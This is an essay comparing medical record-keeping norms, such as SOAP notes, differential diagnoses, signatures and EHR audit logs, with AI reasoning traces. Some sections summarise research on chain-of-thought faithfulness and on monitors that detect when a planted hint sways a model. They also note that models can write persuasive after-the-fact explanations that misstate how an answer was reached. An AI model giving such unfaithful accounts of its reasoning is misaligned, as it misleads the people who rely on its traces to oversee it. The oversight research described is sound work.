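# Clinical documentation norms as a template for auditable AI reasoning

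## What is a medical record for, and what is an AI reasoning trace?

A medical record is the account that health workers keep of one patient's illnesses and treatment. Hospital staff usually call it the chart. It holds the patient's history (past illnesses and operations, medications, allergies, and habits such as smoking), the results of examinations, blood tests and scans, the orders doctors give to the team, and a series of clinical notes, which are dated, signed entries that each cover one encounter or decision. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists, dietitians and physiotherapists all write in it. Many hospitals now keep the chart in an electronic health record (EHR), software that stores the entries and automatically keeps an audit log of who opened or changed what, and when.

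The rules for writing in a medical chart are designed so that somebody can check it later. In the United States, a handwritten entry must carry the date and time in indelible ink, and a doctor who corrects a mistake strikes it out with a single line, so the original stays legible, and initials the change. A 2013 German law requires medical staff to document treatment promptly, keep the record for at least ten years and show it to the patient on request.

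If a doctor records the reasons for a decision, they are mostly in the assessment and plan, the part of the note where the doctor states what seems to be wrong, why, and what to do about it. Suppose a 55-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and the doctor sends him home with tablets for acid reflux. The chart will include the test results and the prescription, but a reader will find out why the doctor thought a heart attack was unlikely only in the assessment and plan.

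### Four purposes of the chart

The likely reader of a note has changed over time. In *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, Chen, Leung and Bajra (2026) list four purposes of a chart note, roughly in the order they arose. The oldest is to remind the doctor of their own earlier reasoning, in case the man with chest pain comes back next week. The second is to inform colleagues who never met him, such as the day shift. Both purposes directly serve the patient's care, and the three physicians regard them as unchanged.

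The note became a legal and administrative record when doctors became liable for malpractice. It now also supports billing and quality control. Chen and colleagues repeat the profession's working rule that an undocumented act is treated as if it never happened, and add that the note should include only what was done. The newest purpose is patient education, which grew with "open notes", the practice of letting patients read what their doctors write. Patients can then follow the reasoning as well as the instructions.

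These purposes conflict. A colleague on the next shift wants the two lines that matter, a billing department wants every item, and the patient wants plain words. Chen and colleagues cite a systematic review by Colicchio and Cimino suggesting that electronic notes often fail to capture what clinicians think about a patient's problems. Structured formats, such as the one Lawrence Weed introduced in 1968, were an earlier attempt to record the reasoning in a form that others could follow and teach from.

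Clinicians have recently begun using AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for them to sign. Dictation machines and templates saved typing, but a scribe can also take over the work of deciding how the findings fit together. Chen and colleagues worry that trainees who skip that work will never learn it, though they acknowledge that hospitals have adopted scribes faster than anyone has studied their effect on clinical reasoning. Their article is an editorial and its four purposes are a teaching scheme, so it isn't evidence of how doctors use notes. The scheme is still a serviceable list of the people a record has to satisfy, and it applies to machines better than one might expect.

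### How a model comes to write out its reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes each token from all the text before it. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Thinking*, explains that a model that has to answer at once must get everything right on the first try, with no scratch work and no change of approach halfway. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called the chain of thought. Each token of the working becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so the model can use a written intermediate result in the rest of the calculation. OpenAI tells its customers to expect a chain of thought of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

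The habit comes from training, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an unusually clear example. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised, describes how the model was trained. DeepSeek started with a base model that had learned to predict text and had it make several attempts at each of a set of problems with checkable answers. Simple rules scored each attempt on whether the answer was right (it matched the known solution, or the code ran) and whether the working was between the required markers. Training then made the better-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek never supplied human-written reasoning for the model to copy. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that as training went on, the responses grew longer, performance rose, and the model began to reconsider what it had already written, often with a "wait" or an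 "alternatively".

That scoring did not reward the working for being readable or for being a true account of how the model reached its answer. R1-Zero's working was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the full model, R1, DeepSeek added a stage of training on selected examples of clean reasoning. In Chen and colleagues' terms, then, a chain of thought begins as a note to self. The model uses it on the way to an answer, and developers have to make it fit for a second reader, which somebody then has to check.

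### Four texts that pass for the reasoning

"The model's reasoning" can refer to any of four texts, which differ in who or what wrote them and what they can prove.

The **raw chain of thought** is everything the model wrote before its answer. Anyone can read it in an open-weight model, whose files are free to download and run. The large American providers withhold it. Anthropic's interface has no setting that returns it, and OpenAI does not expose it. Google's guide *Gemini thinking* explains that customers pay for the full thoughts but receive only a summary. All three companies can provide an encrypted version, which the customer sends back with the next message so that the model can continue its reasoning. A hospital that used such a model could file the encrypted reasoning in the chart but would never be able to read it.

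Users see at most a **summary** of the model's reasoning. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the newer Claude models omit it unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI and Google also send summaries only on request. A summary can look exactly like the original reasoning, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. In a sample in Anthropic's guide, a developer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary goes through Euclid's method line by line (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21) until it reaches 21.

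Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. But Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader would use to judge how sure the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure this. Their experiments used open-weight models, where they could read the original reasoning, and they leave the comparison of originals with summaries to future work.

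The third text is an **explanation written after the answer**, or along with it, for the user's benefit. In the same sample, the user-facing reply opens the explanation afresh, with a statement that the Euclidean algorithm will be used and a new set of steps. Li and colleagues point out that a provider may tune such text for clarity, policy compliance or persuasion, none of which is the same as accuracy about the process. A model can write a plausible explanation for almost any answer, including one somebody else supplied. A doctor who writes up a busy night at the end of the shift is in a somewhat similar position, because they already know the outcome and no longer clearly remember the order of events.

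Finally, there is the **log of actions**, in which the software around the model records the prompt the model received, every search it ran or file it changed, and every result that came back. Google's interface lists the model's thought steps and its function calls (requests for another program to do something) together in chronological order, but they are different kinds of entries. If the list shows that a model queried a database of drug interactions before recommending a drug, the query is a fact that the software recorded, while the summary of why the query seemed necessary is an account that the model wrote. The log of actions corresponds to the audit log of an EHR, which also records events but not the reasons for them.

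People offer the raw chain of thought, the summary and the later explanation as the reasoning behind an output, so the term "reasoning trace" covers all three but not the log.

### Auditable, faithful, monitorable

Vendors use the word "auditable" freely, so it helps to have a test. A decision is auditable if a competent outsider, someone who knows the field but was not there, can reconstruct from the record:

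1. what the decision-maker knew at the time;
2. which options the decision-maker weighed;
3. why one of them won;
4. who answers for the decision.

A good note on the man with chest pain passes because the outsider can find the test results and history, the diagnoses the doctor considered (a heart attack and reflux), the reasons for preferring reflux, and a signature. For an AI system, the log of actions covers the equivalent of the results and history fairly well. A reasoning trace may supply the alternatives considered and the reasons for choosing one, but none of the four texts supplies an equivalent of the signature.

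An outsider who reads a fluent but false account will confidently reconstruct the wrong story, and may have no way to tell from the record alone. AI researchers therefore divide the trustworthiness of a trace into two properties, which they measure separately.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the stated reasons match what actually produced the decision. Li and colleagues set a strict standard for it. The content of a reasoning step must be present in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, and those numbers must help to cause the output. Others settle for a behavioural test. In Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, the reason given is that nobody can observe the computation directly. Their procedure is to show a second model a question and the first model's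 answer, and to ask it to predict what the first model will answer on a related question. The related question might concern a patient who is identical except for a higher genetic risk of diabetes. The second model predicts once without the chain of thought and once with it. If its accuracy is *a*<sub>no</sub> in the first case and *a*<sub>cot</sub> in the second, the score is

(*a*<sub>cot</sub> − *a*<sub>no</sub>) / (1 − *a*<sub>no</sub>),

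the share of the possible improvement that the chain of thought delivers. A predictor that is right 60% of the time without it and 75% with it gives a score of 0.15 / 0.40, or 0.375. The measure is a proxy, and it has a peculiarity that its users acknowledge: a model that gives different answers to the same question from one run to the next will score badly however candid its chain of thought, because no explanation could make it predictable.

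*Monitorability* is the degree to which a reader of the trace can predict or detect what the model is doing. Lewis-Lim and colleagues test it by adding a sentence to a medical exam question saying that most of the doctor's colleagues favour a particular answer, which is wrong. If the model switches to that answer, a monitor (here another model, which reads only the chain of thought) has to detect that the added sentence was responsible. Monitorability depends on the monitor as much as on the trace, so Li and colleagues require a monitor to beat a simple baseline on held-out cases. They also argue that evidence of monitorability does not establish faithfulness, or the reverse. In one of their studies, a monitor failed even though there was some causal evidence for the stated reasoning. In another, a monitor succeeded while the faithfulness of the trace remained unverified.

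### Why compare a model with a doctor

A reviewer reading a medical record or an AI reasoning trace can't observe the thinking itself and has to work from text. Researchers with access to a model's weights can record every activation, which no one can do with a doctor's brain, but they still have to infer a reason from those numbers, and that inference is uncertain.

In *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that cognition is not the same as documentation. They surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed four. The physicians averaged 3.21 on a five-point index of how much of their reasoning they consciously articulate and write down. In open answers, they said that notes usually contain their conclusions but not all the reasoning behind them. One interviewee, a lung specialist with decades of practice, described becoming concerned about patients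 before being able to explain why. The sample is small and the data are self-reported, so the study cannot establish how much reasoning notes leave out, but it suggests that doctors do not regard notes as transcripts of their thinking.

*From Consumption to Reflection* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "Auditable Reasoning Trace", a timestamped record which it calls "a cognitive equivalent of a clinical note, legal memorandum, or audit trail". The record would contain the user's framing of the question, the model's output, the user's reflections on that output, and the final judgment. The user would reflect by answering prompts from the software, such as what evidence would prove the interpretation wrong. The record would be compulsory for decisions in medicine, law or finance.

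This record leaves out the model's chain of thought, because Rosenbacke and colleagues consider it decoration that the model adds once the answer is settled. In their example, a model asked why the sky is blue gives the same answer whether the user wants two steps of reasoning or ten. That is a weak test, since a model that has memorized a fact doesn't need to reason step by step to recall it, but may well need to for a long proof. Lewis-Lim and colleagues read the earlier research as showing that chains of thought are useful both for explaining and for monitoring what models do. The proposal from Rosenbacke and colleagues is also untested, and their paper calls for large-scale testing. Its better idea is to build the record around a person who makes the final judgment and can be asked about it afterwards.

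The comparison between models and doctors has limits. Unlike a doctor, a model has no licence that a regulator can take away. It also has no lasting memory of a case, whereas a doctor may remember something of it when a lawyer asks two years later. Even within a conversation, OpenAI's interface discards earlier reasoning when the customer switches to a different family of models. Finally, a model cannot be personally liable for negligence, as a doctor can, so the answer to the fourth question of the test has to be the name of a person or a company.

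## How does a clinical note justify a decision?

A note justifies a decision if a reader can trace the decision to a stated problem and the problem to the findings. The layout of older charts made this difficult. In the early 1950s the American physician Lawrence Weed, then teaching at Yale, watched medical students on ward rounds struggle to interpret what the doctors had written. Hospitals arranged the record by source, with x-ray reports in one part, prescriptions in another and physicians' notes in a third. To find out why a doctor had sent home the man with chest pain, a reader would have had to look up his blood results, his heart tracing and the doctor's note for that day in separate parts of the record, then guess how the doctor had put them together.

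Weed's remedy reached a wide audience in March 1968 through a two-part article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)* (Weed, 1968) described students, junior hospital doctors and practising physicians as frustrated at every stage of their work. The cures Weed proposed were a better organized record, more use of staff who are not doctors, and a friendlier view of computers. Three decades later, Takeda's *What has Changed after Dr. Lawrence Weed's paper in 1968?* found most of the complaints still valid. Weed had written that the lack of a technique for recording data on several problems at once "almost guaranteed chaos". He objected to progress notes dashed off at random, and to treating the acute problem while neglecting the rest. He thought lack of time was "never a legitimate argument" for disorder, and that a doctor in a hurry should choose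 fewer problems and deal with them properly.

Weed called his alternative the problem-oriented medical record. It opens with a list of all the patient's problems, and each later entry belongs to a problem on that list. Each entry follows a fixed order known as SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the examination and tests show), assessment (what the doctor makes of it) and plan. The entry is ordered like an argument, with the plan based on the assessment and the assessment based on the two kinds of evidence before it. Readers can look up the problem that an entry addresses, and they can easily spot a drug prescribed for no listed problem or a problem with no plan. Weed thought scientists approached their problems in a more orderly way than doctors did, and he wanted medical schools to teach that discipline instead of dispensing facts.

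Weed didn't believe that anyone could keep such a record by hand. His computer system, PROMIS, appeared in 1969 with a touch screen, and he wanted it to guide physicians through a patient's care using rules that experts had drawn up. According to Takeda, few hospitals took to it. Some clinicians found it too authoritarian. Doctors were also used to jotting a few words during the consultation and writing the story up later, and they disliked having to sort their data into problems. Dunea (2015), editor of the journal *Hektoen International*, called Weed's system "well intentioned but complex and impractical", and Weed himself told an interviewer in 2009 that he was disappointed with the progress. Even sympathizers had reservations early on. In *Remembering the Classics*, Schwartz and Schreiner point to a 1973 appraisal by Stephen Goldfinger subtitled "A Critique from A Believer". The problem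 list and the SOAP order outlasted PROMIS, and doctors almost everywhere now use them in some form.

### A note on chest pain, line by line

The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario (CPSO), which regulates doctors in that Canadian province, explains what belongs under each SOAP heading in its *Advice to the Profession*. It recommends the format but doesn't require it. The invented note below shows how the headings might be used for the 55-year-old man. In the note, an ECG is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and omeprazole is a drug that reduces stomach acid.

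1. S: Burning pain behind the breastbone since 10:00, an hour after a large breakfast. Worse lying down. Similar pain after heavy meals for three months.
2. S: No link with exertion. No spread to arm or jaw, no sweating, no breathlessness.
3. S: Smokes ten cigarettes a day. No diabetes, no family history of early heart disease.
4. O: Pulse 76, blood pressure 158/94, oxygen 98%. Heart and lungs normal. Mild tenderness in the upper abdomen.
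5. O: ECG normal at 14:05 and 17:05. Troponin below the laboratory's limit at 14:10 and 17:10.
6. A: Acid reflux most likely. Pain follows meals and is worse lying down; the tenderness fits.
7. A: Considered heart attack because of age and smoking. Unlikely: two normal ECGs and two normal troponins, the second seven hours after onset. Angina not excluded.
8. A: Blood pressure raised, probably from pain and worry. No sign of harm from it.
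9. P: Omeprazole 20 mg daily for four weeks. Home.
10. P: Family doctor within a week, to repeat blood pressure and decide on further heart tests.
11. P: Advised to return at once if pain comes on with effort, spreads, or brings sweating or breathlessness. Patient understands and agrees.
12. 12 May, 18:30. Name, registration number, signature.

A reviewer might read this note from the bottom up. The omeprazole in line 9 treats the reflux diagnosed in line 6, and that diagnosis rests on the pattern of the pain in line 1 and the tenderness in line 4. This evidence is fairly weak, because a heart attack can also feel like burning. If the doctor is wrong, the omeprazole will do little harm, but sending the patient home, which the note records as "Home" after the prescription, could kill him. The support for that decision is in line 7.

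Line 7 is based partly on the symptoms the man does not have (line 2) but mainly on the tests in line 5. The times in line 5 matter because troponin takes some hours to rise after a heart attack begins. A normal result seven hours after the pain started is therefore much stronger evidence against one than an early normal result would have been. A note that read only "troponin normal" would support the same decision much less well. Absent findings are also evidence, and the Ontario guidance includes them under both headings, as "salient negative responses" from the patient and as significant negative findings on examination.

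At the end of line 7, the doctor concedes that angina, which is pain from heart muscle that is short of blood, is still possible. This explains the referral in line 10 to the man's family doctor, with a question about further tests. Without the concession, the appointment would look routine. In Relias Media's *Does Your Charting Explain Your Medical Reasoning?*, Gabor Kelen, an emergency physician at Johns Hopkins University, describes the same difficulty inside the hospital, where doctors on the wards sometimes cannot tell from the chart why the emergency department admitted a patient. In the part of the chart that takes him longest to write, Kelen records which conditions he considered, why he favours one, which he can't rule out, and why he thinks the others unlikely.

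Kelen also wants an explanation for every acute abnormality. A doctor may send a patient home with an abnormal vital sign, but has to write down why that is acceptable, or it will look as if nobody noticed. Line 8 gives this explanation for the blood pressure. The note handles smoking less well, listing it as a fact in line 3 and a risk in line 7 but not mentioning it again. On a problem list like Weed's, smoking would be a problem without a plan, and the next doctor would see the gap at once.

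Suppose the doctor had written only "reflux" in lines 6 to 8. The chart would still contain every finding, test and order. The case is common, so a colleague could probably construct a good argument for sending the man home, but it would be the colleague's reasoning rather than the doctor's. The two troponin tests suggest that somebody had thought of a heart attack, but the chart wouldn't show why the doctor stopped worrying about one, or that angina was still an open question.

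### How far the rules require reasons

The shortened note would still satisfy much of the law on medical records.

To treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, American hospitals must meet a set of "conditions of participation". eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2021) gives the July 2021 wording of the condition on records, 42 CFR 482.24. The condition requires a patient's chart to contain enough information to "justify admission and continued hospitalization", support the diagnosis, and show how the patient fared under treatment. The chart must also include the history and physical examination, the admitting diagnosis, consultants' findings, complications, consent forms, orders, nursing notes, test reports, and a discharge summary.

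The regulation requires information that justifies the decision, and a high troponin and an abnormal ECG in the chart can justify admission even if no doctor explained why. The word "justify" applies only to decisions to admit a patient or keep one in hospital. For the man who went home, the hospital has to support the diagnosis of reflux, but the regulation does not mention diagnoses the doctor rejected, such as a heart attack. According to Medicare's manual for claims reviewers, conditions of participation are not conditions of payment, so a breach threatens the hospital's place in the programme more than its fee for a particular patient.

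One passage of the regulation allows the justification for an order to be kept outside the patient's chart. Hospitals may use standing orders and protocols, which are instructions that staff prepare in advance for a whole class of patients, such as an ECG for everyone who arrives with chest pain. The medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy must approve these orders and protocols and review them regularly, and the hospital must be able to show that they agree with nationally recognized guidelines. A practitioner still has to date, time and authenticate each order in the patient's own record, but the reason for the ECG is in the protocol.

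The General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors in the United Kingdom and can remove them from its register. Its *Good Medical Practice* (2024) says records "must" be clear, accurate, contemporaneous and legible. They "should usually" include clinical findings, treatments and tests, what the doctor told the patient, the patient's concerns, the decisions and agreed actions, and who made the record and when. According to Londonwide LMCs' *Good Medical Practice 2024 summary*, "must" marks a duty that doctors have to meet or justify not meeting, while "should" allows for duties that may not apply or that circumstances may prevent. The list of contents does not include the reasons for a decision. The GMC does expect doctors to be willing to explain to patients why they offer some options and not others, but this duty concerns what doctors tell patients rather than what they write in the record.

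*Recording decisions*, a separate GMC guidance page, comes closer. It advises, as a matter of prudence, that an accurate record of the exchange that led to a decision will help a doctor to "explain and justify" it. It also states that doctors *must* record decisions and agreed actions, including decisions to do nothing, whereas the 2024 text uses only the softer verb.

Ontario has the strictest requirement. CPSO's *Medical Records Documentation* (2000), a policy that the regulator last updated in 2020, requires the record to support the treatment or procedure, meaning that the rationale "is evident in the record". A rationale may be evident without being stated, as when a patient with a broken wrist has a plaster cast. Doctors must also write down a diagnosis or differential diagnosis where one is indicated, and any reason a patient gives for declining a test or treatment. British Columbia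 requires less. CPSBC's *Medical Records Documentation* (2014), which the province's regulator revised in April 2026, requires enough information to explain why the patient came and what the doctor learned. It also requires a clear record of the tests, diagnosis and treatment, but its list of contents doesn't include the doctor's reasons for choosing them.

None of these texts explicitly requires a reason for the riskiest decision in the note, to let the man leave. The American regulation covers reasons to admit, and Ontario's covers treatment the doctor provided. The GMC requires a record of the decision not to act but doesn't list the reasons for it among the things to record. *Navigating 'not doing' in primary care* (Hastings, Finnikin and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness across British guidance for doctors, nurses, paramedics, pharmacists and physiotherapists. Of the 13 entries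 in its table, 12 cover recording events (time, date, people present, actions agreed), seven cover how to document the decision-making process, and only four give specific guidance on recording a decision not to intervene. The paper counts the GMC's *Good Medical Practice* among the seven, which is generous because the GMC's list includes decisions but not the reasons for them.

So a doctor who writes out the argument, as Kelen does, is mostly following professional custom and prudence. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors in legal disputes, says in *Documentation and record keeping* (2021) that good notes help doctors organize their thoughts and notice abnormal vital signs, and let the next caregiver understand the reasons for the tests and treatment.

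### When to write, who signs, how to correct

The rules are much more exact about when an entry must be made. For the GMC, "contemporaneous" means at the same time as the events or as soon as possible afterwards. The American regulation requires the history and examination to be in the chart within 24 hours of admission and before any surgery, and the whole record to be complete within 30 days of discharge. Ontario's doctors must write up each encounter as soon as possible and, if they write on a later day, give both dates. Their regulator's reason is that records become less reliable with delay. Hindsight can distort a late note. If the man with chest pain comes back at midnight with a heart attack, a note written at 18:30 still shows what the doctor believed before anyone knew the outcome, which even an honest note written the next morning can't do.

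The signature links an entry to a person. The American regulation requires whoever is responsible for providing or evaluating the service to authenticate the entry, in writing or electronically. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gives its claims reviewers detailed instructions in *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024). A doctor who forgot to sign may file a signed statement later, but a partner in the same practice may not file it for them. The statement also cannot backdate a signature that was required before treatment began. Reviewers may infer a missing date from nearby entries. If a physician's undated entry sits on a page between a physiotherapy note and a nursing note, both dated October 4, the reviewer should conclude that the physician also came that day.

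Under the same instructions, a scribe who writes a note on a doctor's behalf does not have to sign it. The doctor's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care, whoever typed it. By the same logic, a doctor who signs an AI scribe's draft takes responsibility for all of it.

Doctors often don't sign their notes. Gkiala (2022), in *Assessing the Correct Documentation of Time and Physician Information on Medical Records*, checked every paper record of patients who left the emergency department of Queen's Hospital in Romford, near London, on one day in November 2021. Of 83 records, 89% had a date, 84% a time and 82% the doctor's full name, but only 39% had a signature, which shows who answers for the decision. The same share had the doctor's GMC number. The department then sent reminder emails and put up posters above the doctors' desks. On one day two months later, 58% of 91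 records had a signature and about half had the number, still far short of the hospital's 90% target. Only the rise in signatures was statistically significant. The results cover just two days in one hospital that still used paper, and an EHR fills in most of these fields automatically.

Charts contain mistakes and omissions, and the rules distinguish between ways of fixing them. ICD10monitor's *Making Late Entries, Addendums, and Corrections to the Medical Record* describes a late entry as one that supplies something missing from the original note, and an addendum as one that adds information nobody had at the time. If the doctor remembers at home that the man also mentioned a bad week at work, that belongs in a late entry. If the laboratory revises a troponin result the next day, the doctor writes an addendum. The doctor may not change the existing text in either case. The *Addendum Reference*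 from Noridian, a Medicare claims contractor, calls it crucial that an addendum not alter or delete anything already in the record.

A correction changes the text, so doctors must keep the old version. In Ontario, they can either leave the wrong information in place, legible and labelled as incorrect, or remove it and store it separately, with a notation in the record that lets a reader trace it. Either way, they must date and initial the change. In British Columbia, the deleted words must stay visible, and the record-keeping system must itself record later changes. Once a complaint or lawsuit has begun, the only change doctors there may make is to add a missing clinical fact in a clearly marked late entry, and they can expect trouble in court if they make any other.

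Medicare has moved in the other direction. King & Spalding's *CMS Issues Manual Clarification* summarizes an earlier version of Medicare's manual, which required doctors to mark every later change, give its date and author, and keep the original content. Palmetto GBA's *Entries in Medical Records*, from another Medicare contractor, explains that reviewers had to disregard entries that broke these rules, such as undated or unsigned remarks in the margin. In the 2024 version, CMS still wants changes to be permanently marked, with an identifiable date and author, but it now describes this as best practice and tells reviewers not to refuse a claim over it. Reviewers are to check the signature and refer suspected fraud to investigators. An insurer can tolerate an untidy correction because it mainly needs to know whether the service took place, but someone reconstructing a decision can't, because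 they also need to know the order in which the doctor learned things.

### The audit log

With paper notes, all this depends on the author's honesty, since a doctor can write "18:30" on a note at midnight. EHR software records the time independently.

American hospitals must have such an account under the security rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal law on the privacy of health information. The provision, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in any system that holds electronic patient data. *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls*, a 2017 newsletter from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists what these mechanisms usually capture: attempts to log on, the device, the files a user opens and closes, and each record the user creates, reads, edits or deletes. The rule does not specify what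 to log or how often to review the logs. Each organization decides that from its own risk assessment.

In practice the logs are very fine-grained. *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*, which used logs from the EHR vendor Epic to measure how hard anaesthesia staff worked, explains that each click that displays or changes patient data creates a record of the action, the time, the patient and the user. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* reports that the logs also record the user's location and the edit history of entries. It notes that ordinary users do not see the logs and that they can serve as evidence in malpractice cases.

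That makes the log a second record of the same events, which the author of the note produces without writing it. Suppose the man has a heart attack two days later, and someone asks whether the doctor had really seen the second troponin result before sending him home, as the doctor wrote in line 7. The log can show when the doctor's account first opened that result, when line 7 was entered, and whether anyone changed it afterwards. If the account first opened the result at 19:10, after the man had left, then the note is wrong about what the doctor knew at the time, however good its reasoning is.

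An audit log cannot replace a clinical note. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* points out that software collects the data without an observer, but people still have to interpret them, and that researchers have checked logs against clinicians' actual work by shadowing and timing them. A log can show that someone opened a result, but not that they read it. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of research based on such logs, lists the limitations that researchers reported. Researchers noted in 22 articles that logs miss work outside the EHR, such as a conversation at the bedside, and in 15 that other methods are necessary to understand context and motivation. Of the four questions in the test of auditability, the log helps answer what the doctor could have known and who acted. It shows almost nothing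 about which diagnoses the doctor considered or why they chose one.

The hospital, not the author, controls the log, and it may be a defendant too. HHS warns that malicious insiders can hide their activity if an organization fails to protect its logs, and advises strict limits on access. As a further safeguard, the federal office that certifies EHR products, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has a criterion for "auditable events and tamper-resistance" in the software. In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish this criterion and the one for audit reports (*HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*). Hospitals would still have had to keep logs under HIPAA, but certification would no longer have required proof that a product's logs resist tampering.

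The office significantly scaled back the proposal in its final rule of October 2026, Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. The rule removed 14 of the 60 criteria and kept every privacy and security requirement, according to an investors' newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), HHS has also postponed a larger overhaul of the HIPAA security rule from May 2026 to July 2027, so for now each hospital still decides what its log should contain.

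## What must a recorded differential diagnosis contain?

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. It should include the illnesses the doctor had in mind, which an audit log can't show. The note on the man with chest pain lists only reflux, heart attack and angina. It leaves out two other emergencies that cause chest pain, a clot in the lungs and a tear in the wall of the aorta. A reader can't tell whether his doctor dismissed both within seconds, on good grounds, or never thought of them.

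The entry below is fuller and describes a different invented patient. Its most dangerous candidate diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs. The D-dimer blood test measures a fragment that clots release as they dissolve. All the probabilities are illustrative.

1. Summary: Woman of 38 on the combined contraceptive pill, with one day of sharp right-sided chest pain on breathing in, after a week of cough and fever.
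2. Most likely: viral pleurisy (an inflamed lung lining). For: recent infection, pain on breathing in. Against: nothing found.
3. Less likely: pneumonia. For: cough, fever. Against: clear chest x-ray.
4. Must not miss: pulmonary embolism. For: contraceptive pill, pain on breathing in. Against: pulse 82, oxygen 98%, no leg swelling, no coughing of blood, no previous clot, no recent surgery. Chance before testing about 15%. D-dimer negative. Chance now about 2%.
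5. Must not miss: collapsed lung. Excluded: x-ray shows both lungs fully expanded.
6. Still uncertain: no test confirms pleurisy, and a small clot remains possible.
7. Would change the plan: breathlessness, a swollen leg or coughing blood means a CT scan the same day. Pain beyond a week means a second x-ray.

The one-sentence summary gives the few features of the patient's account and the doctor's findings that the diagnosis has to explain. It also limits which diagnoses a later reader will consider. If line 1 had left out the contraceptive pill, which raises the risk of clots, a colleague skimming the note would have had less reason to consider an embolism.

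The list then needs to rank conditions by both likelihood and danger, because the most likely condition is often not the most dangerous. A collapsed lung is unlikely here, but the patient may die if the doctor misses it. *Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care*, which collected accounts of diagnostic errors from 202 physicians, found that the first, wrong diagnosis was often something common and fairly harmless, such as a benign viral infection (17% of cases) or muscle or joint pain (10%). One physician concluded that "any discomfort above the umbilicus may be coronary artery disease." *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found similar omissions in ordinary notes. Reviewers read 1,469 notes that clinicians in African primary care had entered into an AI advice tool. They had safety concerns about 547, and in 230 of those the clinician had left out a critical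 alternative diagnosis.

Each candidate diagnosis needs evidence for and against it, since a finding helps to choose between two conditions only if it is more common in one than in the other. The woman's cough and fever fit pneumonia and viral pleurisy about equally well, so a doctor who wrote "pleurisy, because of cough and fever" would be citing true facts that don't help rule out pneumonia. The clear x-ray does more to rule out pneumonia, and it appears in the note only because line 3 has a place for contrary evidence.

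Much of the evidence against an embolism in line 4 consists of pertinent negatives, findings that the doctor looked for and did not find. They also show what the doctor was worried about, because doctors ask about previous clots when they suspect a new one. *Quantitative Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning Using Initial Electronic Medical Records* (Takeuchi, Okuhara and Hatakeyama, 2025) tested whether first-visit notes at a Japanese university hospital reveal diagnostic reasoning in this way. Among 248 patients with dizziness and 616 with headache, the diagnosis was associated with which terms a note contained and whether the doctor affirmed or denied them. For example, a record that a dizzy patient did *not* smoke was associated with a diagnosis of fainting rather than vertigo, probably because doctors ask about smoking when they suspect a problem with the heart or blood vessels. The researchers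 compared the notes with the doctor's own final diagnosis, so the results show what doctors write when they believe a diagnosis, not whether it was correct. They also found that terms doctors commonly use to narrow a differential, such as breathlessness and chest pain, were rare, and they suspect that specialists leave out what seems obvious to them.

Doctors often leave out uncertainty as well. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* (Chen, Nagendran and colleagues, 2021) examined the "working diagnosis" on 850 admission forms filled in by doctors below consultant grade at the Royal London Hospital in March 2019. Of these forms, 430 gave several diagnoses and 420 gave only one. Of the single diagnoses, 74% came with no expression of doubt, and 67 named only a symptom or sign. Some of the cases recorded without doubt were surely straightforward. The study could not compare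 the working diagnoses with those at discharge, so it doesn't show how many doctors were overconfident. But when a form records no doubt, the reader can't tell whether the doctor was sure or just didn't mention being unsure.

Line 7 contains instructions for handling the uncertainty. If the woman returns two days later with a swollen leg, the next doctor will know that the first doctor thought this finding should lead to a scan.

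### From 15% to 2%

The one calculation in the note is in line 4, where a negative blood test takes the chance of an embolism from 15% to 2%. To check it, a reader needs two properties of the test. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 95%. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 40%. Together they give the likelihood ratio of a negative result, which compares how often people with and without the disease get one:

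LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125

A negative result is therefore an eighth as common in people with an embolism as in people without one. The rule for combining this with the starting estimate works on odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the test = odds before the test × LR−

The odds before the test are 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.176. Multiplying by 0.125 gives 0.022, and converting that back to a probability gives 0.022 / 1.022, or about 2.2%.

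Counting people gives the same answer. Of 2,000 women like this one, 300 have an embolism and 1,700 do not. The test misses 5% of the 300 (15 women) and is correctly negative for 40% of the 1,700 (680 women). So 695 women get a negative result, and 15 of them, about one in 46, have an embolism.

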